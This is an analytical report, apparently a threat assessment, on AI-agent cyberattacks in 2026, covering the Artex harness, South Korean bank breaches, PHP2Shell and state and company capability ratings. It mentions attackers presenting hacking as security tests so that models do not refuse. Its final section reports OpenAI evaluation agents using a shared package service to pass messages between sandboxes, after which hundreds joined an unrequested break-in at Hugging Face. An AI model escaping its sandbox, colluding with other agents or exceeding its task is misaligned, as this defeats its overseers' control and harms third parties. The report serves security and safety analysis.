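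This evidence is credible but narrow. Aspen Digital describes Provos's result in one sentence, without a success rate or a cost, so the harness might have worked routinely or only after many failures. Repeating a known finding is also easier than making the original discovery. AISLE sells this kind of service, so it has an interest in the claim.

Both results concern finding flaws, but Mythos Preview's clearest lead was in exploiting them. Anthropic measured that lead with a simple harness, and a better one might have narrowed it. Opus 4.6 came out two months before Mythos Preview, so a harness may save an actor about two months of waiting for a model that finds flaws well. It isn't yet known how much time a harness would save in developing exploits.

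### Artex, a harness anyone could download

Artex gave a ready-made harness to people who could not have built one. Its Chinese developer, who goes by Autumn-27, published it on the code-sharing site GitHub in the summer of 2026. The user connects a model and describes a goal in plain language. The software scans the target, tries simple ways in, such as exposed or stolen passwords, and then moves towards databases and mailboxes, according to TechSpot's *FBI says hackers are using an autonomous AI tool* (2026).

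GTG-1002 needed intensive human work to build its harness in September 2025. Less than a year later, Artex, a harness for the same kind of attack, was available for free. Artex may well be cruder than GTG-1002's harness, but a level 1 attack doesn't need a refined harness because it relies on known weaknesses.

Artex does not need a leading model either. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*, reports that DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common in the attacker-controlled copies of Artex that the FBI examined. These models were cheap and capable enough, and they did not visibly resist when the user presented the work as a security test.

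### The South Korean bank breaches

The first of a series of breaches at South Korean financial firms came to light on 30 September 2026. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the attacks affected at least seven institutions and exposed the data of at least 68,000 people. Two firms account for nearly all of these people, with 40,000 at Yegaram Savings Bank and 25,000 at Shinhan Bank, according to *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026). KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 affected customers and Hana Bank 89, according to *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026).

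The data stolen from Shinhan included names, phone numbers, annual incomes and loan limits. These details would help a fraudster pose as a lender, and South Korea's financial regulator warned customers about loan scams. The reported losses are of data only. Coker writes that the attacker got into a service that brokers use to check loan progress at one bank, and a system that supports employees' mobile work at another. TechSpot attributes the breaches largely to weak security, including missing multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password).

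On 7 October, the security firm CrowdStrike reported in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) that it had identified infrastructure behind the campaign. It judged with moderate confidence that the attacker was a Chinese speaker who wanted money, and did not link the attacks to any known group. According to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026), the attacker mainly used DeepSeek v4.1-flash, with GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 as supplements in Claude Code sessions. One day before CrowdStrike's report linked GLM-5.3 to the campaign, Nathan Lambert had pointed out that nobody had publicly linked the model to a serious attack.

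The attacker handled almost everything after the break-ins badly. They left session histories and settings in server folders that anyone could open. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) reports that the attacker had no specific plan for selling the data and asked Claude where such data is sold. In another session, the attacker asked for help with a résumé and entered personal details that point to a 26-year-old in Guangdong province. Those details may be false, since the attacker had first given a birth date that doesn't fit that age. A man who answered the phone number in CrowdStrike's report said he knew nothing about the matter, according to Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry said it was not familiar with the case and that China opposes hacking.

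It is fair to call this person a novice criminal, but they were less clearly a technical novice. Someone who runs servers, connects several models to Claude Code and writes instructions for a security test knows more than most people. The case does establish the scale of attack possible, since one person, probably without help, attacked many banks within about two weeks using a cheap model and a free harness.

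### Copies, stolen accounts and a way in

Autumn-27 withdrew Artex on 8 October. The developer cited misuse, said there would be no further public versions or support, and denied responsibility for illegal use, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). The GitHub page came down, but in an alert on 13 November the FBI warned that Artex was still spreading through modified versions, archived copies and a commercial edition. Greig adds that the research firm Censys had found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed to the internet. Some of those presumably belong to legitimate testers, and such a count would miss many attackers' copies.

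The alert's most quoted figure describes only the fast cases, in which intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged (administrator-level) access in under three hours. The FBI also said that Artex lets people with minimal technical expertise run several complex operations at once.

An attacker still needs servers and computing time to run a model, and both have become easier to steal. Amazon's investigators found groups with links to China using Artex to search for keys that give access to AI models. The groups then used the computing they got with the stolen keys to search for more, Greig writes. Google suspects a China-linked group of breaking into other organisations' cloud accounts and running an open-weight model there, where no AI provider could monitor it, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026). An attacker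 who does this doesn't need to rent a private server, and the records trace back to the victim.

Initial access often depends more on how well the target maintains its security than on the attacker's model. Criminals using Artex got into the security company Barracuda with a former service provider's credential that Barracuda had never cancelled. One breach can also give attackers access to thousands of other organizations. Attackers used Artex to breach ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other firms' computers, and through it reached the Microsoft cloud systems of at least 2,250 customers, as TechSpot reports. Microsoft attributes that operation to hackers backed by the Chinese state.

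Choosing ConnectWise was the valuable decision in that attack. An agent could have made it, since the FBI says Artex can map which organisations trust each other, but nothing published shows whether a person or the software picked the target. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) also describes a group with deliberate aims, which used Artex with DeepSeek and another commercial model against several high-value targets. (CrowdStrike uses "Panda" for groups it connects to China.) The Korean attacker had the same harness and a model from one of the same developers, but ended up asking a chatbot where to sell loan records.

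### False leads, noise and defenders

Agents produce many results that people have to check. GTG-1002's model invented some of its findings, and even a good model's results need sorting. By 22 May 2026, a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview had found 23,019 possible flaws, which people had to sort. Aspen Digital counts 1,587 of them as confirmed and of high or critical severity. The rest were not all false, because the total includes less serious flaws.

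How much this hinders an attacker depends on the attack. An agent can check a stolen password by trying to log in. Agents can also recover from some failures without help. In a ransomware attack that the security firm Sysdig documented in July, an agent rewrote its exploit code in 31 seconds after the first version failed. But judging whether a stolen document matters to a foreign ministry takes knowledge that an agent can't get from a quick test.

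Trying everything makes noise. Artex generates so many attempts that it sets off alarms, and it succeeds anyway when it works faster than people respond. A theft works if

t(attack) < t(notice) + t(respond).

Security teams detect a noisy agent quickly, but if the whole attack takes three hours and the team needs four to investigate, the thief still succeeds. Defences that need no human reaction, such as a second proof of identity or a cancelled credential, avoid this delay.

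Speed helps much less when the intruder wants to stay. If defenders have a 1 per cent chance of discovering an intruder on any given day, the intruder has about a 16 per cent chance of remaining hidden for 180 days (0.99¹⁸⁰ ≈ 0.16). If the daily chance is 0.1 per cent, this rises to about 84 per cent. These rates are invented, but they show why an espionage service would greatly value a degree of stealth that a data thief doesn't need. Tests on undefended ranges are a poor measure of that stealth.

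Defenders' slowness in repairing flaws helps every attacker. Aspen Digital cites a dashboard showing that the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use in an attack has fallen below one day. Over the same period, the median time to fully repair flaws on the American government's list of those known to be exploited has risen from 32 days to 43. An attacker with an older model therefore has weeks to use a published flaw while many machines remain vulnerable.

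### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Many defenders expected a disaster in October 2026, when the PHP Foundation released emergency fixes for two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs on servers across the web. Researchers had used AI to find the flaws, soon known as PHP2Shell, which could let an outsider run code on a server without logging in. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to exploit them to 17 October, four days before the fixes.

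Attempts to exploit the flaws soon became very common. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that by the morning of 26 October one laboratory's decoy servers and sensors had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. A researcher at Perplexity saw 35 attacks succeed against decoys, but had configured those machines to be unusually easy to exploit. Nobody had publicly reported a successful attack on a real organisation except Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, which had just retracted its finding that attackers had used the flaws against a European government agency.

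Denis Calderone of the security firm Suzu Labs told SC Media UK that many attempts, an exploit that works on one server, and an exploit that works across many configurations are three different things. CrowdStrike had similarly said on 23 October that it expected obstacles to weaponising the flaws to limit widespread exploitation at first.

Somebody had in fact already succeeded. On 28 October the Israeli security firm Dream disclosed an operation it had observed three days earlier, by an actor with suspected links to China. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) gives the numbers at each stage:

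| Stage | Firewalls |
|---|---|
| Reachable from the internet | about 19,000 |
| Returned their software version | about 5,000 |
| Ran a suitable version in one of four chosen countries | 240 |
| Under the attacker's full control | 25 |

*PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) gives 24 for the last figure. With either figure, the attacker compromised about one in ten of the final targets and about one in 800 of the firewalls on the first list. Three of the compromised machines belonged to a network affiliated with the US government, and the attacker then concentrated on those.

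AI tools seem to have helped the attacker. Dream found Claude Code on the attacker's servers, along with a hacking platform set up to use DeepSeek and Kimi models, and thought AI had helped write nearly 40 scripts. But the attacker had also developed an exploit for one manufacturer's product in a laboratory and combined it with a separate flaw to gain full control. Other actors had access to the same models that week, but most were sending requests that failed.

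In a second, even quieter campaign, 21 hijacked machines slowly scanned 216 hosts, according to the security firm CYFIRMA. The firm attributed the scanning with moderate confidence to a Korean-speaking operator connected to Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. CYFIRMA's chief executive told The Hacker News that the operators abandoned a machine at the first sign that someone was blocking it (*PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity*, 2026), which is almost the opposite of how Artex works.

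The flaws have kept causing trouble, and on 23 November Arghire (2026) described a related one in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*. But on 3 December Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether the industry had overreacted, which suggests there had been no mass compromise. Patches and the rush to install them probably helped prevent one, so the outcome doesn't prove that the flaws were harmless. It does suggest that the ability to turn a flaw into a reliable attack on many different systems was still scarce in late 2026, even though capable models were widely available.

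### What now limits a novice and a state service

A novice can get a harness for free, rent a cheap model through a reseller and run both on an ordinary server. The main limit is now the target's defences. The Korean attacker got in through side systems that banks had protected poorly, and there is little reason to think that using GLM-5.3 instead of DeepSeek's Flash model would have let the attacker into the better-protected ones. The second limit is the attacker's judgement. The same attacker couldn't confidently turn the data into money or stay anonymous. Advice from a model may help with both, but it hadn't helped enough by October.

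State services have long had staff who can choose targets, check results and write exploits, and they can afford infrastructure that is hard to trace. Secrecy is probably the hardest thing for them to secure in operations that have to last, because agents work quickly partly by generating noisy activity that can expose an intruder. The suspected state groups that hijacked cloud accounts to run a private model, or scanned a few hundred hosts slowly, spent extra effort and time to stay hidden. Not every state operation needs secrecy. The ConnectWise attackers accepted the noise of Artex, as did whoever used the tool in the breaches of American agencies, and they gained wide access before anyone stopped them.

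Model quality matters most against targets that have patched their known flaws and monitor their networks. Breaking into them requires new exploits, and a better model could save an attacker months of expert work. A measured lag of four or five months is therefore most relevant to capable actors attacking hard targets. For a novice attacking a neglected server, a good enough model has been available for some time, and the date that mattered was the release of Artex.

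## Which states could do it

A state's ability to reproduce an AI-run attack depends mostly on how it would get a model and whether it has people who can run the operation. What it has already done with AI helps check those two assessments, and its reasons to attack or hold back help predict whether it would try.

The judgements below are about whether a state could run an equal operation in December 2026, even if it used someone else's model. "Yes" means a chance above 90 per cent, "probably" means 60 to 90 per cent, "possibly" 30 to 60, and "unlikely" below 30. Confidence is rated separately. It is high when there is good evidence about both the model and the operators, moderate when the evidence about one of them is indirect, and low when the judgement is mostly inference.

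Public evidence of how states use AI is lopsided. Google can see what a hacking group asks the company's Gemini model, but not what the group asks a model on a private server, so a state that does its most serious work in private will look less advanced than it is. Most of the companies that publish such evidence are American or from countries friendly to the United States, and they have little reason to expose their own governments' operations.

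### "Chinese-speaking", "China-linked" and "state-directed"

China has the longest public record, but reports about it use similar phrases that mean different things. "Chinese-speaking" describes a person, and the only evidence for it may be the language of some notes. "China-linked" usually means that the servers, tools or targets resemble earlier activity from China. "State-directed" means that a government ordered or paid for the operation, and showing this requires evidence of an employer, a client or an instruction.

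| Operation | Who attributed it | Description of the attacker | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean banks, autumn 2026 | CrowdStrike | A Chinese speaker who wanted money | Moderate |
| Government systems in Asia, June 2026 | Hunt.io | "Consistent with" activity based in China | No level given |
| US agencies, reported December 2026 | US officials, through The New York Times | Hackers tied to China | "Suspected", with no level given |
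| GTG-1002, September 2025 | Anthropic | A Chinese state-sponsored group | High |

These differences matter more for intent than for ability. If one Chinese speaker with a free harness can break into several South Korean financial firms, a Chinese intelligence service can surely do the same, but that case is not evidence of what Beijing wants.

Attributions tend to become more definite as other publishers repeat them. Hunt.io, the security firm that found the June campaign, declined to name a group. Deepwatch, another security firm, labeled what appears to be the same campaign "Chinese State-Sponsored". An attacker's choice of tools can also mislead. Palo Alto Networks studied an attacker who ran DeepSeek's model inside an open-source agent, which looked for weaknesses, downloaded public exploits and tried them without help. Someone in any country could have done that, so using a Chinese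 model is poor evidence that an attacker is Chinese.

Beijing's denials are mostly general. The Foreign Ministry did not address the specific evidence in its replies on GTG-1002 and the South Korean breaches. But the accusers have often kept part of their evidence private, so outsiders have to decide how far to trust them.

### What Chinese operators have done with AI

Hunt.io found the June campaign because the operators had left a directory on one of their servers open to the internet. *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026) describes the directory's 2,431 files, which included victims' source code, attack scripts and logs, with notes in Simplified Chinese. The operators had scanned more than 5,890 government hosts in ten countries and scored them automatically. They broke into a Thai government system that held employees' names and national identity numbers, and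 an Afghan government system for citizens' complaints. In Taiwan, they compromised a chemical company and a telecommunications equipment maker, and studied eight other firms without breaking in.

The report's full title lists the United States among four targeted countries, but the operators had made little progress there. They had probed two NASA hosts and built unfinished copies of web pages belonging to the D.C. Council and a Pennsylvania county. They had also extracted administrators' account details from a large payment company. Hunt.io treats the financial targets as a second objective of the same group. That mix of targets would fit a contractor with a sideline as well as a government service.

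The operators used Claude Code to run commands and keep sessions going, and DeepSeek V4-Pro to do the reasoning. Claude Code can work with other companies' models, as it did for the attacker in South Korea, so the operators may not have used Anthropic's models. In that case, Anthropic would have seen few or none of their requests.

GTG-1002 relied on an American model in September 2025. Nine months later, the June operators were using a Chinese open-weight model, V4-Pro, for reasoning. It was not especially strong, and AISI had found it weaker than older American models on a long simulated attack. The campaign clearly meets one half of the test for level 1, which is to break into a few of many targets. Whether it meets the other half is less certain, because Hunt.io does not estimate how much of the work the AI did and thought that inconsistent file names suggested several people had been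 working independently.

An attack on Taiwan's government in early July was more automated. *Dark models* (Kang Lee, 2026) summarises the findings of the Israeli firm Dream, which called it the first near-autonomous AI attack on a government. Up to eight agents worked over four days. They mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records, then turned towards the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. Dream could not tell which model the agents used. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the intrusion without naming a source, so the case is good evidence for level 1 but weak evidence about China.

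According to Kang Lee, the Taiwanese firm TeamT5 observed state-affiliated Chinese groups more than double their volume of attacks after they handed reconnaissance and malware development to DeepSeek and other open models. Volume is a crude measure, because doubling the attempts might produce twice as many break-ins or hardly any more. Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted 2.4 million intrusion attempts a day against government networks in 2024 and 2.63 million in 2025, and officials there had come to treat such numbers as routine.

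Google's evidence suggests that state groups vary widely in how far they have got with AI. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* lists several Chinese groups covered in the September edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Basin Castle asked language models to profile valuable targets, translate deceptive messages, write disguised malware and solve problems after a break-in. Ravine Castle used Gemini throughout its operations, including for propaganda and for research on how to pass leaked data to journalists anonymously. A third group was experimenting with AI development tools to build a system that would automate break-ins and the work that follows them.

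Only that third project resembles an agentic attack, and Google described it as an experiment. The fastest automated operation Google described came from a criminal group, TeamPCP, which planned, built and ran a mass theft of credentials in under six hours. Either the state groups had no lead over criminals in automation, or they did their most automated work where Google could not see it.

By November Google thought that attackers' use of AI agents had crossed a "Significant Threshold", as the subtitle of the new edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) put it. *Google: ‘The era of autonomous attacks has arrived’* (Mancini, 2026) reports that the company placed the threat at "Stage 5", in which AI models carry out several steps of an attack with at least one human operator involved. Google also said that attackers were using autonomous systems to scan software updates, work out which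 flaw each update fixed and build an attack on it. That exceeds level 1 but falls short of level 3, because the software's maker has already found the flaw. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, said the attacks relied on speed and scale rather than groundbreaking methods.

### The breaches of American agencies

The most serious accusation against China has the least public evidence behind it. On 4 December, The New York Times cited American officials in reporting that hackers tied to China were suspected of breaching several US agencies. The affected systems included sensitive networks that the CIA and FBI use. Reuters could not independently verify the report, according to The Jerusalem Post, whose headline calls the systems "classified" although its story says only "sensitive". AsiaOne reports that the White House and the FBI did not immediately respond to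 questions, and that CISA, which defends civilian government networks, declined to comment.

The published accounts omit how the hackers got in, how long they stayed, what they took and how much of the work the software did. The hackers used Artex, one of several such frameworks, as the title of Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) indicates. People outside China can also get Artex, so its use adds little to the case against China, and the officials presumably had other grounds for their suspicion.

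If the officials are right, a level 1 attack can reach targets that ought to be among the best defended in the world. The breaches may owe as much to weak defences as to the attackers' skill. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, responded by calling on the administration to rebuild CISA, which has lost staff to job cuts and has had no Senate-confirmed head for nearly two years.

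### Zhipu and the Chinese military

China's own companies give it a route to a model that no foreign government can close. The most important of them for hacking is Z.ai, which the House committees still call by its former name, Zhipu. It is on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, so American firms need a licence to export controlled goods to it. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee also thought the company's military connections important enough for a separate annex to their November report, under the title "Zhipu and the PLA Cyberspace Force". (The PLA is the People's Liberation Army, and the Cyberspace Force is its branch for operations in computer networks.)

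A close relationship between Z.ai and the Cyberspace Force would add less to the military's abilities than it might seem, because GLM-5.3's weights are public and anyone can download them. Z.ai could still provide a working model some weeks before release, a version without trained refusals, and further training on the kinds of system the Cyberspace Force wants to attack. The further training may be the most valuable, given how much Z.ai gained from training GLM-5.2 further.

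China also has many operators. On 26 August the US Justice Department seized the domains of two hacking platforms that it linked to a Chinese contractor. According to Kang Lee, the contractor's clients included the Ministry of State Security and the People's Liberation Army. The group had been active since 2018 and breached US Department of Energy laboratories in 2024. Its scanning platform had already spread reconnaissance across many machines without AI agents, which suggests that such groups could add agents to their work with little trouble.

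The record suggests that at least some Chinese operators are not restrained by the risk of exposure. After GTG-1002, Uren (2025) argued in *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China* that AI's speed and scale would most benefit those who care more about hacking everything than about staying hidden. The breaches since then fit that view, although quieter Chinese operations would be missing from the record.

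China can carry out level 1 and level 2 attacks (high confidence for both). It can reach level 2 because the Chinese model Kimi K3 has completed an attack on an undefended network unaided, and GLM-5.3 has since surpassed Kimi K3 at building exploits. Kimi K3 succeeded in only one of ten attempts, but a state has the resources to try repeatedly.

China could probably reach level 3 (moderate confidence). GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's test of exploit-building but fell well short of it in the Japanese test. China has specialists who could finish some of the work the model can't complete. TrendAI's *2026 H1 APT Report* found China-aligned groups using generative AI to sharpen exploits in the first half of the year. But nobody has publicly shown that a Chinese state group has used a zero-day that an AI system both found and exploited.

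### The United States and its close allies

The American government has better access to advanced models than any other state, because it can use the leading ones first and decide who else gets them. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how the government relaxed the licence rule it had imposed on Anthropic on 12 June 2026. A second letter, on 26 June, exempted certain trusted partners from the rule for Mythos, the more specialised model, which otherwise went only to approved American institutions. Fable, the other model, became generally available abroad again on 1 July, with tighter safeguards. An executive order in June also set up a standing process for the government to review frontier models before release.

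Governments can get early access to AI companies' discoveries as well as their models. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) said that unspecified findings by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, according to AsiaOne. The agency evidently knew more than it published. It both protects American systems and spies on foreign ones, and knowing about a weakness helps with both.

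American operators are the easiest part to assess. The NSA and the military's Cyber Command have long experience of foreign operations, and RAND wrote its top tier of attackers with such states in mind. No American counterpart to GTG-1002 is publicly known, but this is weak evidence that no such operation has taken place, given who publishes reports on hacking.

Uren expected Western governments to keep to slow and patient methods. That seems right for level 1, since an intelligence service that wants to stay in a network for years gains little from a tool that sets off alarms. It is less convincing for level 3, the hardest level, because an AI system can find and test exploits on the service's own computers, where the target cannot detect it. People can then use those exploits as carefully as they like. Secretive services may therefore gain more from level 3 than from level 1, the easiest.

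The United States, however, also has an interest in getting flaws fixed. Programmes such as Project Glasswing find flaws so that software makers can repair them, and each repair removes one that American spies might have used. The government has to choose between defence and attack for each flaw, whereas a state that runs less of the world's software has less to lose by keeping flaws secret.

The United States could carry out all three levels of attack (high confidence). The level 3 judgement is based on Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, the government's access to the strongest models, and operators who could turn the models' output into an operation.

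America's allies also have good operators, but their access to advanced models is less assured. Britain is the best-documented case. Its AI Security Institute had Mythos Preview in April and tested it in a full simulated intrusion. An American developer was therefore willing to give an allied government a model that the public could not use. The institute tests models for safety and is not an intelligence service, so its access does not prove that British spies have the same.

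Woodward and Rogoyski write that in June businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to closed models without warning, and that the French president said European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. An ally that lost access would have to use a model like GLM-5.3 instead. Close allies could therefore carry out level 1 (high confidence) and level 2 (moderate confidence), and probably level 3 (moderate confidence).

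### The limits that Anthropic tried to set

A developer may also try to limit what its own government does with a model. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk in itself. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A federal court in California had ruled in August that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

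The dispute is only weak evidence that companies can restrain a state's use of AI in attacks. Anthropic's two conditions concerned weapons and domestic surveillance, and neither would have ruled out hacking a foreign government. If one developer refuses, a government can also use another's model, or an open-weight model that comes with no conditions. Switching models would hardly matter at level 1, but it could delay a government at level 3, where one company's model may be months ahead.

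The appeals court's reasoning may have a more lasting effect. If a supplier's control over its model counts as a risk to the customer, governments have a reason to demand copies they can run themselves, without the supplier's filters or logs. Supplier logs provided the outside evidence that exposed GTG-1002.

### Russia, North Korea and Iran

None of these three states produces a leading model. Trend Micro's *Annual APT Report 2025* predicted that Russia and North Korea would struggle to keep pace with the United States and China, and would rely on other people's AI platforms through 2027. (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", a skilled and patient hacking group that usually works for a state.) There were already signs of this reliance in late 2025. The AI Track's *Threat Actors Manipulating AI to ‘Enhance All Stages’ of Malicious Attacks* describes malware that queries a language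 model for new code while it runs. Google had linked examples to Russia's APT28 and North Korea's UNC1069, and the models involved included the American Gemini and the Chinese Qwen.

Reliance on foreign models is less of a handicap than it was when Trend Micro made its forecast, because these states can now download GLM-5.3. Sanctions make it harder for them to buy a server that can run it, but they could rent one through companies abroad or steal computing time, as other attackers have. They can't make the next model themselves, so their best tools depend on what Chinese developers choose to release.

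All three governments have denied accusations of hacking in the past. The attributions below come from security companies, which often signal some doubt with words such as "suspected" and "nexus".

Most of Russia's known uses of AI are for concealment. Besides the malware that rewrites its code, suspected Russian actors have put AI-written decoy code into their programs to make them harder to analyse, according to Larsen's summary of Google's May 2026 findings, *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle*. Concealment suits a state at war that needs long-lived access to closely monitored networks. Recorded Future (2026) found that Russian state groups continued to target Ukraine and the Baltic states in 2025 while increasing their activity against the United States and Canada. Russia's operators are experienced, so it could run a level 1 campaign (yes, high confidence),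 although nobody has publicly caught it running one.

North Korea mainly wants money, which it can steal when sanctions block trade. SecurityWeek reports that the group Midnight Neptune, also known as UNC1069, uses AI in its operations to help steal cryptocurrency. iAfrica's *Google warns of rising AI use by state-backed hackers in late 2025* reports that a second group, UNC2970, used Gemini to prepare approaches to people in the defence industry. The May 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* also noted North Korean and Chinese interest in using AI to find and exploit flaws.

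A thief benefits from speed and many attempts and needs access only until the money is moved, so agentic attacks should appeal to North Korea more than to a service that wants to stay hidden. But the slow, cautious scanning that CYFIRMA linked to North Korea's Lazarus group suggests that the country's hackers do not all work the same way. North Korea could carry out level 1 (yes, moderate confidence).

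Iran's documented uses of AI are the most modest. APT42, which SecurityWeek calls Calanque Ion, has used Gemini and other tools to find email addresses, research targets, invent convincing identities and translate messages. The group gets in by winning people's trust, and a language model helps with that even if it can't write an exploit. These requests also look harmless to a provider. If Iranian groups were using a private model for hacking, Google would not have seen it. Iran could probably carry out level 1 (moderate confidence), since the harnesses are free and the known weaknesses are the same for everyone.

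Russia, North Korea and Iran differ less at level 2. The test allows no human help after the start, so a state's operators cannot make up for a weak model, and all three states can download the same weights. Each could probably reach level 2. Confidence in this is moderate for Russia and North Korea and low for Iran, where there is less evidence of anyone building agents.

The states differ again at Level 3, because an open-weight model that completes some exploits and nearly completes others is much more useful to a team that can finish the job. Russia and North Korea possibly have both the model and such a team, and Iran is unlikely to (low confidence for all three). Larsen reports that in May Google identified a zero-day exploit that it believed someone had developed with the help of AI, the first it had found in criminal hands. If a criminal group could manage that before GLM-5.3 existed,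 a state with decent specialists might well do so now, which is a reason not to set any of these estimates too low. However, "with the help of AI" does not specify how much the people contributed.

### States that depend on others' models

Woodward and Rogoyski divide the world into producer states (the United States and China) and dependent states (everyone else, to varying degrees). They wrote mainly about defence. A country is badly exposed if its enemies attack with frontier models and its own defenders cannot use them, and a foreign government can put it in that position within days.

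The same division applies to attack, but open weights weaken it considerably, because no producer state can withdraw a model that another state has already downloaded. Training a frontier model is beyond almost all smaller states, so Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that they aim for control over inference, which means running models on computers they control. A state that does this to protect its hospitals and power stations will also have the hardware for an agentic attack, and outsiders would find it hard to tell the two purposes apart.

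However, open weights do not turn the states that depend on them into producers. Chinese developers could stop releasing their best models, and the House Homeland Security Committee mentions reports that Beijing has considered limiting overseas access. Woodward and Rogoyski pass on a warning that Beijing might restrict them after someone used Chinese models to attack Chinese interests. Weights already released would remain available but become outdated. An attacker could use them against neglected systems for years, but would be less likely to break into well-maintained ones as defenders used newer models to find and repair flaws.

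Fear of losing access to frontier AI may also lead more states to build their own models, or at least to try. Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI with satellite navigation. The United States kept the power to deny its GPS signal in a crisis, and Europe built its own system despite decades of alliance. The comparison probably overstates what most states can do, since leading models cost more every year and go out of date much faster than a navigation system.

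Among dependent states, therefore, the quality of the operators now matters more than the source of the model. A state with an established hacking service could probably run a level 1 campaign and complete a level 2 intrusion (moderate confidence for both), and possibly reach level 3 with its own exploit writers (low confidence). A state without such a service could download the same model files but would have few people to choose targets, check results and hide its traces. It could possibly run a level 1 campaign, more easily if it hired a contractor. Many states in either group would hold back because they fear retaliation by a stronger neighbour or because their likely targets are their trading partners.

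### The judgements side by side

Each entry gives the judgement for December 2026, followed by the confidence in it.

| State | Level 1: supervised campaign | Level 2: unaided intrusion | Level 3: new exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, high | Yes, high | Yes, high |
| Close US allies, such as Britain | Yes, high | Yes, moderate | Probably, moderate |
| China | Yes, high | Yes, high | Probably, moderate |
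| Russia | Yes, high | Probably, moderate | Possibly, low |
| North Korea | Yes, moderate | Probably, moderate | Possibly, low |
| Iran | Probably, moderate | Probably, low | Unlikely, low |
| Other states with an established hacking service | Probably, moderate | Probably, moderate | Possibly, low |
| Other states without one | Possibly, low | Possibly, low | Unlikely, moderate |

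## Which companies could do it

The relevant companies are the developers of leading AI models, contractors that hack for governments, spyware sellers, and ordinary businesses with rivals to spy on. The leading developers have stronger models than most states can get, and in July 2026 one developer's agents broke into another company during testing without anyone telling them to. That accident is good evidence of what the models can do but little evidence of whether their developer would attack anyone, so capability, accidents and deliberate misuse should be judged separately.

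The table uses the same scale as the states table. It gives the chance that a company could run an equivalent operation in December 2026 if it chose to, using anyone's model, followed by the confidence in that judgement. Chinese developers such as Z.ai have about the same rating as China because China's rating already depends on their models.

| Kind of company | Level 1: supervised campaign | Level 2: unaided intrusion | Level 3: new exploits | Deliberate AI-run attack publicly documented |
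|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes, high | Yes, high | Yes, high | None, though both have had accidents |
| Contractors with state customers | Yes, moderate | Probably, moderate | Possibly, low | Suspected at most |
| Leading spyware sellers | Yes, moderate | Probably, moderate | Probably, low | None |
| Large ordinary companies with security staff | Probably, moderate | Possibly, low | Unlikely, moderate | None |

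### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could build exploits. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, each requiring an agent to use a particular flaw to break into a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability and ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that should have had no open route to the internet. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and, CyberScoop reports, had trained to be highly persistent. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, accounted for roughly 5 per cent, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators.

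Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the tasks. These make up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident, so the trouble came mostly from stuck agents. All the sandboxes got software packages from a shared internal service. On 8 July a stuck agent used it to leave a message where other agents could read it.

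METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, sent three investigators to OpenAI for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used this improvised message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the great majority took no part in the attack.

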